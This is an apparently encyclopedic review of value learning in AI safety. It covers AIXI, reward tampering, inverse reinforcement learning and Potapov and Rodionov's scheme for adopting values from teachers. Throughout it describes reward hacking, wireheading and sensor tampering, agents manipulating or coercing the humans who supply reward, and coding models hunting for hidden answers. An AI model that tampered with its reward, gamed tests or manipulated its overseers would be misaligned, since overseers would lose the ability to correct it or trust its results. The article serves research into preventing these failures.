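# Value learning by observing other agents

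## The problem of fixed rewards and the proposal to learn values from others

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which a machine learns what people value and acts on it, instead of pursuing a goal that its designers wrote down in advance. The machine can learn from instructions, ratings, or the behaviour of the people and machines around it. The approach grew out of a worry about reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A capable program may find ways to raise the score that nobody wanted, and several researchers have argued that no choice of score would prevent this. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed making the machine uncertain about its goal and having it learn the goal from experience. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (Potapov and Rodionov, 2013) gave the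 fullest formal version of value learning based on observing others. In this version, an "infant" agent with no settled values adopts those of "mature" agents, who may be humans or machines.

### Agents, rewards and value functions

A robot vacuum cleaner is an example of an *agent*, which perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The *state* is its current situation, such as which room it is in, how much charge its battery holds and where the dirt lies. Its *actions* include driving, sucking and emptying the bin. After each action it receives a *reward*, which is a number, such as 1 for every gram of dirt it picks up. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, for example "suck if the floor is dirty, otherwise drive on". Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time.

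The task is difficult because rewards add up over time. Suppose one gram of dust lies in the hallway and ten grams in the kitchen, and the robot has enough battery to clean only one of them. Cleaning the hallway gives a reward of 1 now. Driving to the kitchen gives nothing now and 10 later. The *value function*, written Q, is the agent's estimate of the total future reward that follows from an action in a given state. Here Q is 1 for cleaning the hallway and 10 for driving on, so a robot that follows Q drives on. (Most methods also reduce later rewards a little for each step of delay.) "Value" in this technical sense is only a forecast of reward. Potapov and Rodionov's proposal depends on turning this forecast into an aim that the agent keeps after the rewards have changed or stopped.

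A robot can get *bodily reward*, which Potapov and Rodionov call "somatic", from built-in signals such as its battery level. If the owner presses a button on the remote control whenever the robot does well, that is *social reward*.

The rule of 1 per gram is already flawed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recalls a textbook case in which a robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. A designer who notices this can reward clean floors instead, but the robot may then do well by locking the children out of the room. The problem extends beyond household robots. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025), most state-of-the-art AI systems are now trained partly with rewards. Either people write the reward function by hand, or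 a second network supplies it after learning to predict how a person would rate the behaviour.

There is an argument that even extensive patching may not give a designer a reward that is safe to maximise. The argument is easiest to follow with an idealised agent that never fails for lack of skill.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of such an agent. In each cycle, it acts, then receives an observation and a reward. It starts with no knowledge of its world, so it considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has seen so far, given its actions. Each program is a candidate model of the world, and each additional bit of length halves a program's weight. AIXI drops any program whose prediction turns out false. To choose an action, it calculates the total future reward for every course of action, using these weights to average over the models,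 and takes the first step of the best course.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\bigl(r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. q is a program, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and U is a universal computer that runs q on the agent's actions a and outputs observations o and rewards r. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that yield a particular history. The bracketed term is the total reward from the present cycle k to the end of the agent's life, m. The alternating "max" and "sum" represent planning, in which the agent can pick its best action in each future cycle but can only average over the observations and rewards that follow.

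For example, suppose that only two programs fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5 (real ones would be far longer). Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Action A gives a reward of 1 if the first program is the true world, and action B gives a reward of 5 if the second is. Otherwise, each gives 0. A is then worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and B is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, so AIXI takes B, even though it assigns a probability of 0.8 to B giving no reward. If B gives no reward, the 5-bit program is ruled out, and AIXI takes A from then on.

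Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) state in *From AGI to ASI* that no other agent can expect more reward than AIXI on average across all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more, though another agent may do better in any single world. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it. Computers can run simplified approximations, and Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, a small form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error without knowing the rules.

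The bracketed part of the formula fully specifies AIXI's goal, and it contains only rewards. It has no term for clean floors or for the people who live in the house.

### Why a better reward does not help

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates the problem with a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately clever program will try to win, but a cleverer one will notice that it could alter its sensors to always report 1. Researchers call this wireheading.

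To see why the second course can be the better one, it helps to separate two quantities that normally coincide: the reward that an honest referee would give for the true position on the board, and the reward that arrives at the agent. A reward maximiser ranks its actions by

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,r}B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r$$

where B(s | a) is the probability, by the agent's lights, that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of *receiving* reward r in that state. The referee's honest verdict does not enter. Say the program expects to win 60 per cent of its games. Playing is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it has a 90 per cent chance of doctoring the sensor, and gets −1 when it fails, tampering is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

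Improving the reward so that it measures exactly what the designer cares about changes what the agent receives without tampering, but an agent that tampers with the reward signal can still set it to the maximum. Tampering loses its advantage only when the attempt is too risky or when the agent is certain to receive the highest possible reward anyway. A penalty for tampering does not affect an agent that succeeds, because the penalty would have to arrive through the channel the agent now controls.

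Putting people in charge of the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate them. An agent rewarded when humans smile has as much reason to force them to smile as to make them happy. Potapov and Rodionov name this and seizing the reward channel as the standard ways for such a scheme to go wrong. Amodei and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an agent with a human in its reward loop has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Hutter imagines AIXI as the brain of a humanoid robot whose reward comes partly from its battery level and partly from a teacher. He lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the behaviours to examine before anyone releases such a robot.

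Hutter was less worried about tampering, though. He thought AIXI would "likely" not hack its own reward system, because doing so would kill the agent and leave it with little long-term reward. The same passage refers readers to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who argued that reward learners will delude themselves in this way. Hutter's reason doesn't apply to an agent that secures its power supply before tampering, because that agent gives up no long-term reward.

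As a claim about ideal reward maximisers, the argument is close to true by definition, and *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, describes wireheading this way. Everitt and Hutter also ran a reward learner in a toy world of 20 states, some of which doctored the reward, and it always went to a state with the doctored maximum of 3. But the learner could move to any state and had each state's reward in advance, so the experiment illustrates the definition more than it predicts what a real system would do. A real system would first have to discover the exploit. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues (2019) see no reason in principle why an advanced learner could not do this, since humans see such exploits easily.

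A less secure assumption is that training an agent on reward makes it care about reward. It may come to care about something else. Bengio and colleagues describe a video-game agent that got reward only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) offers a partial check by putting several language models in small grid games that keep two scores, a visible one and a hidden one for what the designer really wanted. In the game called Tomato Watering, the agent can water tomatoes or step onto a square that makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible score and 3.4 on the hidden one. The gap is clear, but the model also performed poorly on the visible score, which can reach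 about 55. The prompts left out the aim of each game, so confusion could explain part of the gap. In another game, where the agent should drive laps round a track, stating the goal explicitly raised one model's hidden score from −9 to 22, while a stronger reasoning model reached 48 without that hint. Training smaller models directly on the visible score widened the gap between the two scores.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found related behaviour in frontier coding models, for which passing a set of software tests counts as solving the task. Gui gave them unseen problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest problems, by looking through the project's history and the file system for a newer copy of the code. Gui interprets this as a shortcut that the models learned in earlier training, where such searches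 succeeded. None of these models took over its reward channel, but both studies document a milder problem, in which systems trained on a stand-in for success pursue the stand-in.

### From fixed rewards to learned values

One solution is to score states of the world instead of incoming signals. A chess program that scores the position on the board gains nothing from a doctored sensor. Such an agent has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to the state of the world or to how it unfolds over time. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a wider class of these functions. But somebody has to write the function down, which is easy for chess and much harder for "make humans happy". A new agent has no concept of a human or of happiness to which a designer could attach a number, so the function has to be learned.

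*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng developed around 2000, already offered a way to look at behaviour and find the reward function that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. If a man walks past the kettle to the coffee machine every morning, a reward function that ranks coffee above tea fits what he does. Classical IRL assumes that the person acts optimally, or nearly so, and many different reward functions usually fit the same behaviour equally well. IRL remains in use. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, treats the reward models that developers train on human data as practical IRL.

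Dewey made uncertainty about values part of the agent. The agent resembles AIXI, but in place of a reward it has a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has seen and done. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the pool. A LessWrong post, *Value learners and wireheading*, illustrates the idea with a drone that can bring someone a sandwich either at home or at work. Suppose the drone assigns a probability of 0.7 to her wanting it at work and 0.3 to her wanting it at home, and that a correct delivery is worth 1. Flying straight to her office then has an expected utility of 0.7. If the drone can ask her first, and asking reduces utility by 0.1, then asking has an expected utility of 0.9. Such an agent has a reason to find out what people want, which a plain reward maximiser lacks.

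An agent that learns its values can also have an incentive to learn the wrong ones. Everitt and Hutter give the chess program two candidate utility functions. The first has probability 2/3, is the true one, and values losing at −1. The second has probability 1/3 and values losing at +1. Both value a neutral position at 0. Under these beliefs, the expected value of losing is −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the program should avoid it. But suppose the program learns from a reward signal that it can rig. If it loses on purpose and makes the sensor report 1, then by its own rules of inference only the second function can explain the evidence. It would become certain that losing was the aim all along, so it values this plan at 1. Everitt and Hutter propose permitting only actions for which the rewards the agent predicts match those it would expect from its present beliefs about utility. They prove that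 this removes the incentive for an agent that takes a single action. They also note that IRL in its simplest form has the same incentive problem.

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Bill Hibbard proposes a different precaution, which is to separate learning from acting. The paper describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which learning human values requires powerful AI, but making powerful AI safe requires knowledge of human values. The proposed solution has two stages. A first agent only observes and reports a model. While human-level surrogate agents, which Hibbard assumes to be safe, interact with people, the first agent searches for the most probable model of everything it observes, including each person's values. A second, "mature" agent then acts in the world. To evaluate a possible future, it has the modelled version of each person rate that future between 0 and 1, then combines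 the ratings in a way that gives more weight to raising the lowest.

The mature agent consults people's values as they stood when the first stage ended, which answers the worry about forced smiles. If it used their later values, it could raise its score by altering people until they were easy to please. Hibbard does not prove that the mature agent avoids all unintended behaviour. He argues only that nearly everyone rates human extinction close to zero, so a utility function built from their ratings will also assign it a value close to zero. That holds if the modelled people answer as the real ones would. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), Hibbard noted that these ideas are close to those Russell had just set out in his book *Human Compatible*.

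Potapov and Rodionov start from similar ideas but reject the two-stage life. They argue that a model of the world can never be finished, because people with unknown values keep being born. They also argue that an infant agent doesn't need perfect safety, because its model lacks the concepts it would need to form dangerous plans. Its values, world model and abilities should therefore develop together. Early on, the agent receives rewards from its teachers. It then attaches values to generalised states, which are compressed descriptions of situations that it learns along the way, and acts on those values instead of seeking further reward. Potapov and Rodionov quote the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in which the reward function must be fixed and values serve only to bring in more reward. They propose the reverse, that the agent must learn its values and reward serves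 only to start the learning. Later, the agent should be able to do without special rewards and infer what mature agents value from their behaviour.

The proposal is modeled on how children are raised, a comparison Armstrong (2015) also draws in *Motivated Value Selection*. The comparison makes the idea attractive but proves little, and Potapov and Rodionov state that they have no theoretical proof of safety.

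Part of Potapov and Rodionov's objection to Hibbard is also mistaken, because Hibbard had already suggested that the mature agent relearn its model at intervals, perhaps at every step, to keep up with births and changing values. Hibbard also warned that a changing utility function brings its own risks. The remaining dispute is whether a learner may act before it knows what people value. Potapov and Rodionov can allow this only as long as the learner's abilities do not get ahead of its values. Today's language models fit that condition badly. In the usual training process, as Genewein and colleagues describe it, a model first learns to predict internet-scale text, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model therefore already has extensive knowledge when it receives its first reward.

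### Inferring values and adopting them

All these proposals require the agent to infer what others value and to adopt those values as its own aim. Doing one does not guarantee the other. AIXI is the clearest example. If its world contains people, a good model of that world will include what they want, because this helps predict what they do. But AIXI would use this knowledge to collect reward. Potapov and Rodionov observe that the pure agent has no means of using anyone else's values, even when its own model contains them. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, likewise argues that any safe system must both learn what people value and be motivated by that knowledge.

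Adopting values also requires care about what the agent adopts. A robot that watches people in the morning will infer a desire for coffee, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, "we don't want the robot to want coffee". It should want the person to have coffee. In their model, the robot receives the same reward as the human but doesn't know at first what produces it. Adoption is therefore built in, and the robot only has to infer what the human values. The video-game agent that ran past the coin failed at adoption, because it took up a different goal even though its designers supplied a correct reward throughout.

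Some of the evidence about the proposal concerns inferring values, and some concerns adopting them. Proofs about what behaviour can reveal concern only inferring, as do experiments that estimate people's values from their choices. Simulations in which a teacher's rewards stop test adopting, because the teacher supplies the values as rewards and the open question is whether the agent still acts on them afterwards. A simulated learner that only watches another agent must do both, as must the extended AIXI in theory. Designers of empathic agents build in the adopting from the start. A language model that picks up traits from another model's output may adopt them without having inferred them.

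## Theory: how an extended AIXI turns rewards into values of states

The first part of Potapov and Rodionov's theory is mainly about adopting values, because teachers supply them as rewards. The agent has to find out which features of the world the rewards depended on, and then pursue those features after the rewards stop.

Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, had already argued that a designer can't fix even a simple aim such as survival in advance. A single agent can't learn anything from a value function with one number for "alive" and another for "dead", because it has never been dead. Pain and pleasure are better guides, but an agent sometimes has to bear pain or forgo pleasure to stay alive. Human societies build up more complex values over time and pass them on. Given enough time, an AIXI-like agent could learn a great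 deal from a society, but Potapov and colleagues acknowledge that it might never learn values this way.

### Why AIXI has no states to value

A robot vacuum cleaner with a value function needs a list of states, such as "hallway, battery low". AIXI has no such list, because each of its candidate world models is a whole program. One program may well simulate a house with a child in it, but no part of the program is labelled "child", and another program that fits the history equally well may be organised differently. A designer who wants the agent to value the child's safety therefore has no identified state to assign that value to.

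The latest observation can't serve as a state either. For example, it takes at least two camera frames to show which way a ball is rolling. Potapov and Rodionov appeal to a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens, which implies that a finite run of observations is enough to reconstruct the state of the world if that state has a finite number of dimensions. But there are far too many possible runs for the agent to learn a value for each. Even a camera with 100 black-or-white pixels has 2<sup>100</sup> possible frames, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, and the agent would never see most of them.

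The agent therefore has to treat many different stretches of experience as the same situation. It does this using the generalised states, which Potapov and Rodionov get from a theory of data compression.

### One shared program and many short descriptions

According to the *minimum description length* principle, the best model of some data is the one that minimises the length of the model plus the length of the data when encoded using the model. AIXI's preference for short programs rests on the same idea, but AIXI looks for one program that covers its entire history. Practical systems divide the task into parts. For example, image-recognition software analyses each picture separately. If this is done naively, every description has to repeat whatever the pictures have in common.

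Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, offer a compromise, the *representational* minimum description length principle. A representation is a program S that can rebuild any piece of data of a certain kind from a short description. For every piece f<sub>i</sub> there must be a description q<sub>i</sub> such that U(S, q<sub>i</sub>) = f<sub>i</sub>, where U is again a universal computer. The best representation is the one that minimises

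$$\ell(S)+\sum_i \ell(q_i)$$

where ℓ is length in bits. Suppose that ten photographs of rooms cost 1,000 bits each to describe separately, or 10,000 in all. A shared program of 600 bits, which captures how walls, floors and furniture usually look, might cut each description to 450 bits. The total is then 600 + 10 × 450 = 5,100 bits. For a single photograph the shared program would not be worth having, since 600 + 450 is more than 1,000, but it pays for itself from the second photograph on.

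Each description has a regular part, such as the arrangement of the furniture, and a random part, such as the grain of the picture.

A shared program also makes the search for a model take much less computation. Finding a description of n bits by trying every possibility takes up to 2<sup>n</sup> attempts. With three descriptions of 10 bits each, a joint search has to cover 2<sup>30</sup> combinations, or about a billion, while three separate searches cover 3 × 2<sup>10</sup> = 3,072. (Both figures must be multiplied by the number of attempts needed to find S.) However, separate descriptions miss some of the connections between the pieces, so the total is longer than the best single program.

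A further difficulty is that an agent's experience is continuous, unlike a set of separate photographs, so someone or something has to decide where to divide it. Potapov and Rodionov acknowledge that their principle was designed for problems that are already divided.

### The modified equations

Applied to an agent, the pieces of data are stretches of its history. S is its general knowledge of what the world is like, and each description q<sub>i</sub> can serve as a generalised state. Potapov and Rodionov put these in place of AIXI's whole programs:

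$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\;\max_{p\,:\,U(p,\,x_{<k})=a_{<k}a}\;\sum_{\{q_i\}\,:\,U(S,\{q_i\},\,a_{<k})=x_{<k}}2^{-\ell(\{q_i\})}\,V^{\,p,\{q_i\}}_{k:m}$$

Here x<sub>&lt;k</sub> is everything the agent observed and received as reward before cycle k, and a<sub>&lt;k</sub> is everything it did before then. The policy p must agree with the agent's past actions and take action a next. The sum runs over every set of descriptions that reproduces the history when S reads it, and shorter sets get more weight. V is the total reward from cycle k to cycle m if the agent follows p in the world they describe. The agent still maximises reward at this point, but its model of the world now has parts.

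Those parts allow a value function of the ordinary kind. To get the value of action a in generalised state s, the agent keeps only the sets of descriptions in which the current state is s:

$$Q(s,a)=\max_{p}\sum_{\{q_i\}\,:\,q_k=s}2^{-\ell(\{q_i\})}\,V^{\,p,\{q_i\}}_{k:m}$$

The other conditions on p and the descriptions stay the same. The value of the state, Q(s), is the value of the best action available in it.

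For example, let s be "hallway, dog asleep" and let a be vacuuming. Suppose two sets of descriptions fit the history and end in s. One is 4 bits long and predicts a total reward of 10, and the other is 5 bits long and predicts 4. Then Q is 10/16 + 4/32 = 0.75. To turn this into an average reward, the agent has to divide it by the combined weight of the two sets, 3/32, which gives 8.

The published formula leaves out this division. The omission doesn't affect comparisons between actions within one state, because the divisor is the same for all of them, but it distorts comparisons between states. A state that appears in only one 7-bit set and has a predicted reward of 20 would get a value of 20/128, or about 0.16, and would rank below the hallway. The division is easy to add, and the theory needs it because the agent is supposed to compare states from here on.

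Teachers supply rewards while the agent explores. At the end of this period, the agent stores Q and stops revising it. Afterwards, it works out which generalised state it is in, or would be in after a given action, and looks up that state's value. It can act on the stored values alone or add them to any reward it still receives. Potapov and Rodionov simulated the second option with a teacher whose rewards stop.

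Any reinforcement learner that has finished training also acts on stored values and ignores new rewards. Potapov and Rodionov think this is not normally enough because the agent's understanding of the world is incomplete when training ends. As that understanding improves, the values need to change, which requires either more rewards, which the agent might seize, or a person to rewrite the values by hand, which is very difficult.

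### How values at one level guide learning at the next

Their way out is to leave the old states and values in place and build new ones on top. A second representation takes the sequence of first-level states as its data and compresses that, a third compresses the second, and so on:

$$U\bigl(S^{(l)},\{q^{(l)}_i\},a_{<k}\bigr)=q^{(l-1)}_{1:n}$$

where l is the level and n is the number of states at the level below. Each description at level l usually covers several at level l − 1. In a house, first-level states might be moments such as "person at the stove" or "plate on the table", and a second-level state might be "dinner". The agent needs the higher levels in any case, because a list of separate descriptions doesn't predict anything. To forecast its next state, it has to find the pattern in the sequence.

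The agent predicts and plans mostly at the highest level it has reached. The lower levels keep their fixed values and pass them to the level above, where these values serve the same purpose that rewards did at the start.

This gives teachers a way to influence the agent without sending it rewards. Suppose the robot has learned, from its owner's button, that being in a room with people is worth 5 and being shut in a cupboard is worth 1. Later it begins to recognise longer patterns, including "vacuuming while the baby sleeps". The owner can now discourage this without the button by putting the robot in the cupboard each time. Because the pattern then leads to a state worth 1, the robot learns to assign it a low value. Potapov and Rodionov think parents do much the same when they appeal to what a child already cares about.

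They prefer this to supplying true rewards forever, which leaves a reward channel that the agent could seize, or writing values by hand into the agent's most advanced model of the world. But they see permanent control by teachers as a problem too, and would rather have the agent identify people's values for itself, which requires a world model that contains other agents.

The hierarchy covers states much better than actions. A state such as "dinner" may last an hour, while a turn of the robot's wheels lasts a fraction of a second. To plan at the higher level, the agent needs actions on the same scale, such as "open the door". In their paper on representations, Potapov and Rodionov suggest building these from elementary actions but say they have no criterion for choosing them. They write out the equation for Q at only one level.

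### Frozen values preserve past mistakes

A stored value is still a record of past reward. If the reward was flawed while the agent was learning, the value will be wrong too, and freezing the value makes the error permanent.

Freezing the values of states protects only against reward faults that begin after the freeze. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. An ordinary learner would revise the value it assigns to the shower once somebody fixed the sensor, but a robot that had already frozen that value would keep trying to stand there.

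The robot has trouble detecting such a fault because it learns about each state's reward only by being in that state, so if the reward it observes there is too high, no other state provides evidence against it. Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can solve the problem without some assumption about which rewards are faulty. For every possible world, they construct a second world in which each true reward r (on a scale from 0 to 1) becomes 1 − r, but the faults make the agent observe exactly the same rewards as before. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other. In the worst case, it falls short of an agent that knows the true rewards by at least half as much as the worst possible agent does.

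The agent can do better if it can learn about a state while in a different one, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen whether showering is good for robots. If at most q states give false information, the agent can find the true reward of any state that it can learn about from more than 2q states, because most of the reports must be right. With two faulty states, five reports are enough. One report is enough if it comes from a state that the designers have made safe, such as the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and careful human evaluations can realistically meet these conditions. Watching an expert is less reliable, because the expert's choice shows only how the states within reach compare with each other.

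Potapov and Rodionov's infant has none of these extra sources in its first stage, when it only collects rewards. Using states it already values to steer it doesn't correct the error either. If the robot overvalues the shower, an owner who shuts it in the bathroom to punish it will teach it the opposite of what she intended.

A simpler precaution would be to weaken the agent's preference for the highest-valued state. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that picks at random among all states valued above some threshold. They assume a simplified world where rewarding states are plentiful, the agent can stay wherever it likes, and at most 0.1 per cent of states are faulty. There, this agent loses no more than about 0.06 per step on average, on the same scale from 0 to 1, while agents that always choose the best-looking state can lose nearly everything. Potapov and Rodionov don't consider this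 method, but their agent could apply it to its stored values.

An agent might learn from sound rewards and only later become able to tamper with them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes between changing the function that computes the reward and changing the information that goes into it. Stored values help with the first kind of tampering, provided the agent acts on them alone, because changing the reward then no longer makes a plan look better. In the additive version, the agent still counts incoming reward, so it still has an incentive to seize it.

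Stored values do little to protect an agent from doctored information, because a generalised state describes what the agent's sensors report. A robot that tapes a photograph of a clean kitchen over its camera will conclude that it is in a clean kitchen, unless its representation has a separate state for a covered camera. Potapov and Rodionov want the agent to value states of the world instead of rewards, but their equations attach the values to compressed sensory data. Whether the two are equivalent depends on how good the representation is.

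### New representations can break old values

Potapov and Rodionov point out that a representation S built from early experience will stop being the best one as new data arrive, and that arbitrary changes to S would break the links between states and values. They therefore add levels on top of S instead of rebuilding it from the bottom.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied the general problem. An agent whose goal refers to the movement of atoms has no obvious way to pursue it after adopting quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. De Blanc's worked example is simpler. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. To translate the goal, de Blanc's program searches for a mapping between the two models that allows each to predict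 what the other predicts, both about the effects of moving left or right and about what the agent sees. In the best result from ten attempts, the ends of the new corridor corresponded to the ends of the old one, and the middle position was split about equally between the two old middle positions. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

That answer is sensible, but the corridor is one of the easiest possible cases, and de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

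Keeping the old levels avoids the need for a translation, but it also keeps their inability to distinguish some situations. Suppose a care robot has a first-level state "person lying on the sofa", with a high value because the people it saw there during training were resting. Later it learns to tell a resting person from an unconscious one, but only at the higher level. The first level still assigns the same high value to both. Potapov and Rodionov concede that low-level values don't discriminate very well. They would rely on teachers to teach the robot the difference in value, so the teachers would have to notice that it is missing.

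This is in some tension with their paper on representations, which warns that building levels one at a time from the bottom up is practical but not robust, because finding the best overall description requires searching all levels together. The paper proposes letting the levels support or suppress each other's descriptions. But a higher level can then change which first-level state the agent assigns to a scene, and so change the scene's value, even though the stored numbers stay the same.

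Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes the closest alternative to this scheme. Hibbard also attaches values to a model that the agent learns, but the designer provides specifications in advance, and the agent matches them to objects in its model. To write the specifications, the designer has to make assumptions about a world model that doesn't exist yet. Potapov and Rodionov avoid this by using rewards to identify the valuable states, but their scheme then depends on the quality of the rewards.

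### Does an infant agent need to be safe?

Potapov and Rodionov claim that an infant agent lacks the concepts to form dangerous plans. This is plausible for elaborate plans, such as deceiving a teacher over several months, but much less convincing for simple exploits.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that competence often precedes comprehension, and describes experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains. The rats had no concept of a reward channel, but they pressed the button so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep. Everitt and colleagues describe a program in a boat-racing game that collected points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, and lost every race. It had no concept of a reward channel either. An infant agent does a great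 deal of trial and error, which is enough to find exploits of this kind.

The equations don't ensure that the agent's values improve at the same pace as its abilities. The agent improves its representation by compressing whatever it observes, which requires only data and computing time. Learning good values also requires teachers' time and attention. A designer could slow the agent down until its teachers caught up, but the theory provides no way to measure the agent's abilities or its values.

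A partly educated agent also has a problem that Armstrong raised about value learning in general. Unlike an agent learning facts, an agent learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it will try to manipulate the process. For example, the robot that dislikes the cupboard can avoid it by not vacuuming while the baby sleeps or by vacuuming when its owner is out, and both options are equally good by its existing values. Steering an agent through states therefore brings back some of the incentive to deceive teachers that the scheme was supposed to remove. Armstrong reports a complete solution for agents that hold probabilities over several possible utility functions, but it would need adapting for Potapov and Rodionov's agent, which holds one set of stored values at each level.

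Potapov and Rodionov do not claim to have ruled any of this out, and their theory consists of definitions, without theorems.

### AIXI with any utility function

Wyeth and Hutter supplied some of the missing mathematics in December 2025, for a different version of the problem. Their agent has no rewards unless the designer includes them. It has a utility function u, which assigns a number to a complete history of actions and observations, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected u under AIXI's usual beliefs. Others had proposed such agents but had not shown in general that a best policy exists.

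An optimal policy does not always exist. Suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at time t is worth 1 − 1/t. Pressing it at the second step gives 0.5, at the tenth 0.9, and at the hundredth 0.99. It is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function u to be *continuous*, meaning that any two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. They show that an optimal policy exists under this condition.

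Some of the programs among AIXI's world models stop producing output at some point, and no algorithm can filter them all out in advance. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how to interpret the missing probability, a question that the use of rewards had hidden. They see no strong argument for the usual interpretation, that it is the agent's chance of dying, and propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next, with the agent assuming the worst.

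Whether the agent interprets the end of the interaction as death or as ignorance can change what it does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, starting at one half. Always playing safe then has a value of 1. Always taking the risk has a value of 2/3 if the end means death. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst, which here is a reward of 1 at every later step, because this world has no smaller rewards. Wyeth and Hutter note only that this raises the value, but working out the sum gives 4/3, so the agent takes the risk. When all rewards are zero or more and zero is possible, the two interpretations agree, and the agent's value function is the standard one.

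The pessimistic interpretation also has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate u from below, with steadily improving lower bounds, then a program can approximate the agent's expected utility in the same way. Under the death interpretation this fails for some utility functions, for example when rewards can be negative. Neither version of the agent can run on a real computer. Wyeth and Hutter also say that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism.

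The theory takes the function u as an input, so it does not address how an agent could infer or adopt values. The proof that an optimal policy exists holds whether u is benevolent or disastrous. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the work, Wyeth says that a safe and useful utility function is probably not easy to write down and that the paper does not tackle this problem directly.

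The function u is also limited to what the agent does and observes, so it has the same weakness as generalised states when the agent can fool its own sensors. Alex Mennen made this objection to an earlier proposal of the kind in a 2012 post, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*. Mennen's alternative was a utility function that takes the program generating the world as an input, U(q, a<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>m</sub>), so that faking the observations gains the agent nothing. But such a function has to determine whether anything good happens in an arbitrary program, when nothing inside the program is labelled. Potapov and Rodionov started from this same difficulty.

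The two theories partly fit together. Once the values of Potapov and Rodionov's agent are frozen, its utility function u can be defined as the discounted sum of the stored values of the states it passes through. If those values are bounded and the discounts have a finite sum, u is continuous, so Wyeth and Hutter's result guarantees that an optimal policy exists. But the guarantee applies only to a fixed u. The utility function changes each time the agent adds a level and learns new values there, and no theorem yet shows whether the agent would favor the change.

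## Theory: other agents in the world model, and whose values to adopt

In the second half of Potapov and Rodionov's theory, the agent infers by itself what the people and machines around it value, then adopts values from them to act on. Nearly all of the mathematics concerns the inference.

### A world model with agents in it

Plain AIXI will accept any program as a model of the world. Potapov and Rodionov give their agent a layout to fill in:

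$$\tilde q=\Bigl(q_{\text{env}},\ \bigl\{p^{(i)},\,a^{(i)}_{<k},\,x^{(i)}_{<k}\bigr\}_{i=1}^{N}\Bigr)$$

Here q<sub>env</sub> is the part of the world that has no compact description as an agent, such as the walls of a house or the weather. There are N other agents. For each of them, the model contains a program p<sup>(i)</sup>, which picks that agent's actions, and a supposed history of what the agent has done (a) and observed (x) so far. The environment program has to fit these together. Given everyone's actions, it must return everyone's observations, including those that the learner really made:

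$$U\bigl(q_{\text{env}},\,a_{<k},\,\{a^{(i)}_{<k}\}\bigr)=x_{<k},\,\{x^{(i)}_{<k}\}$$

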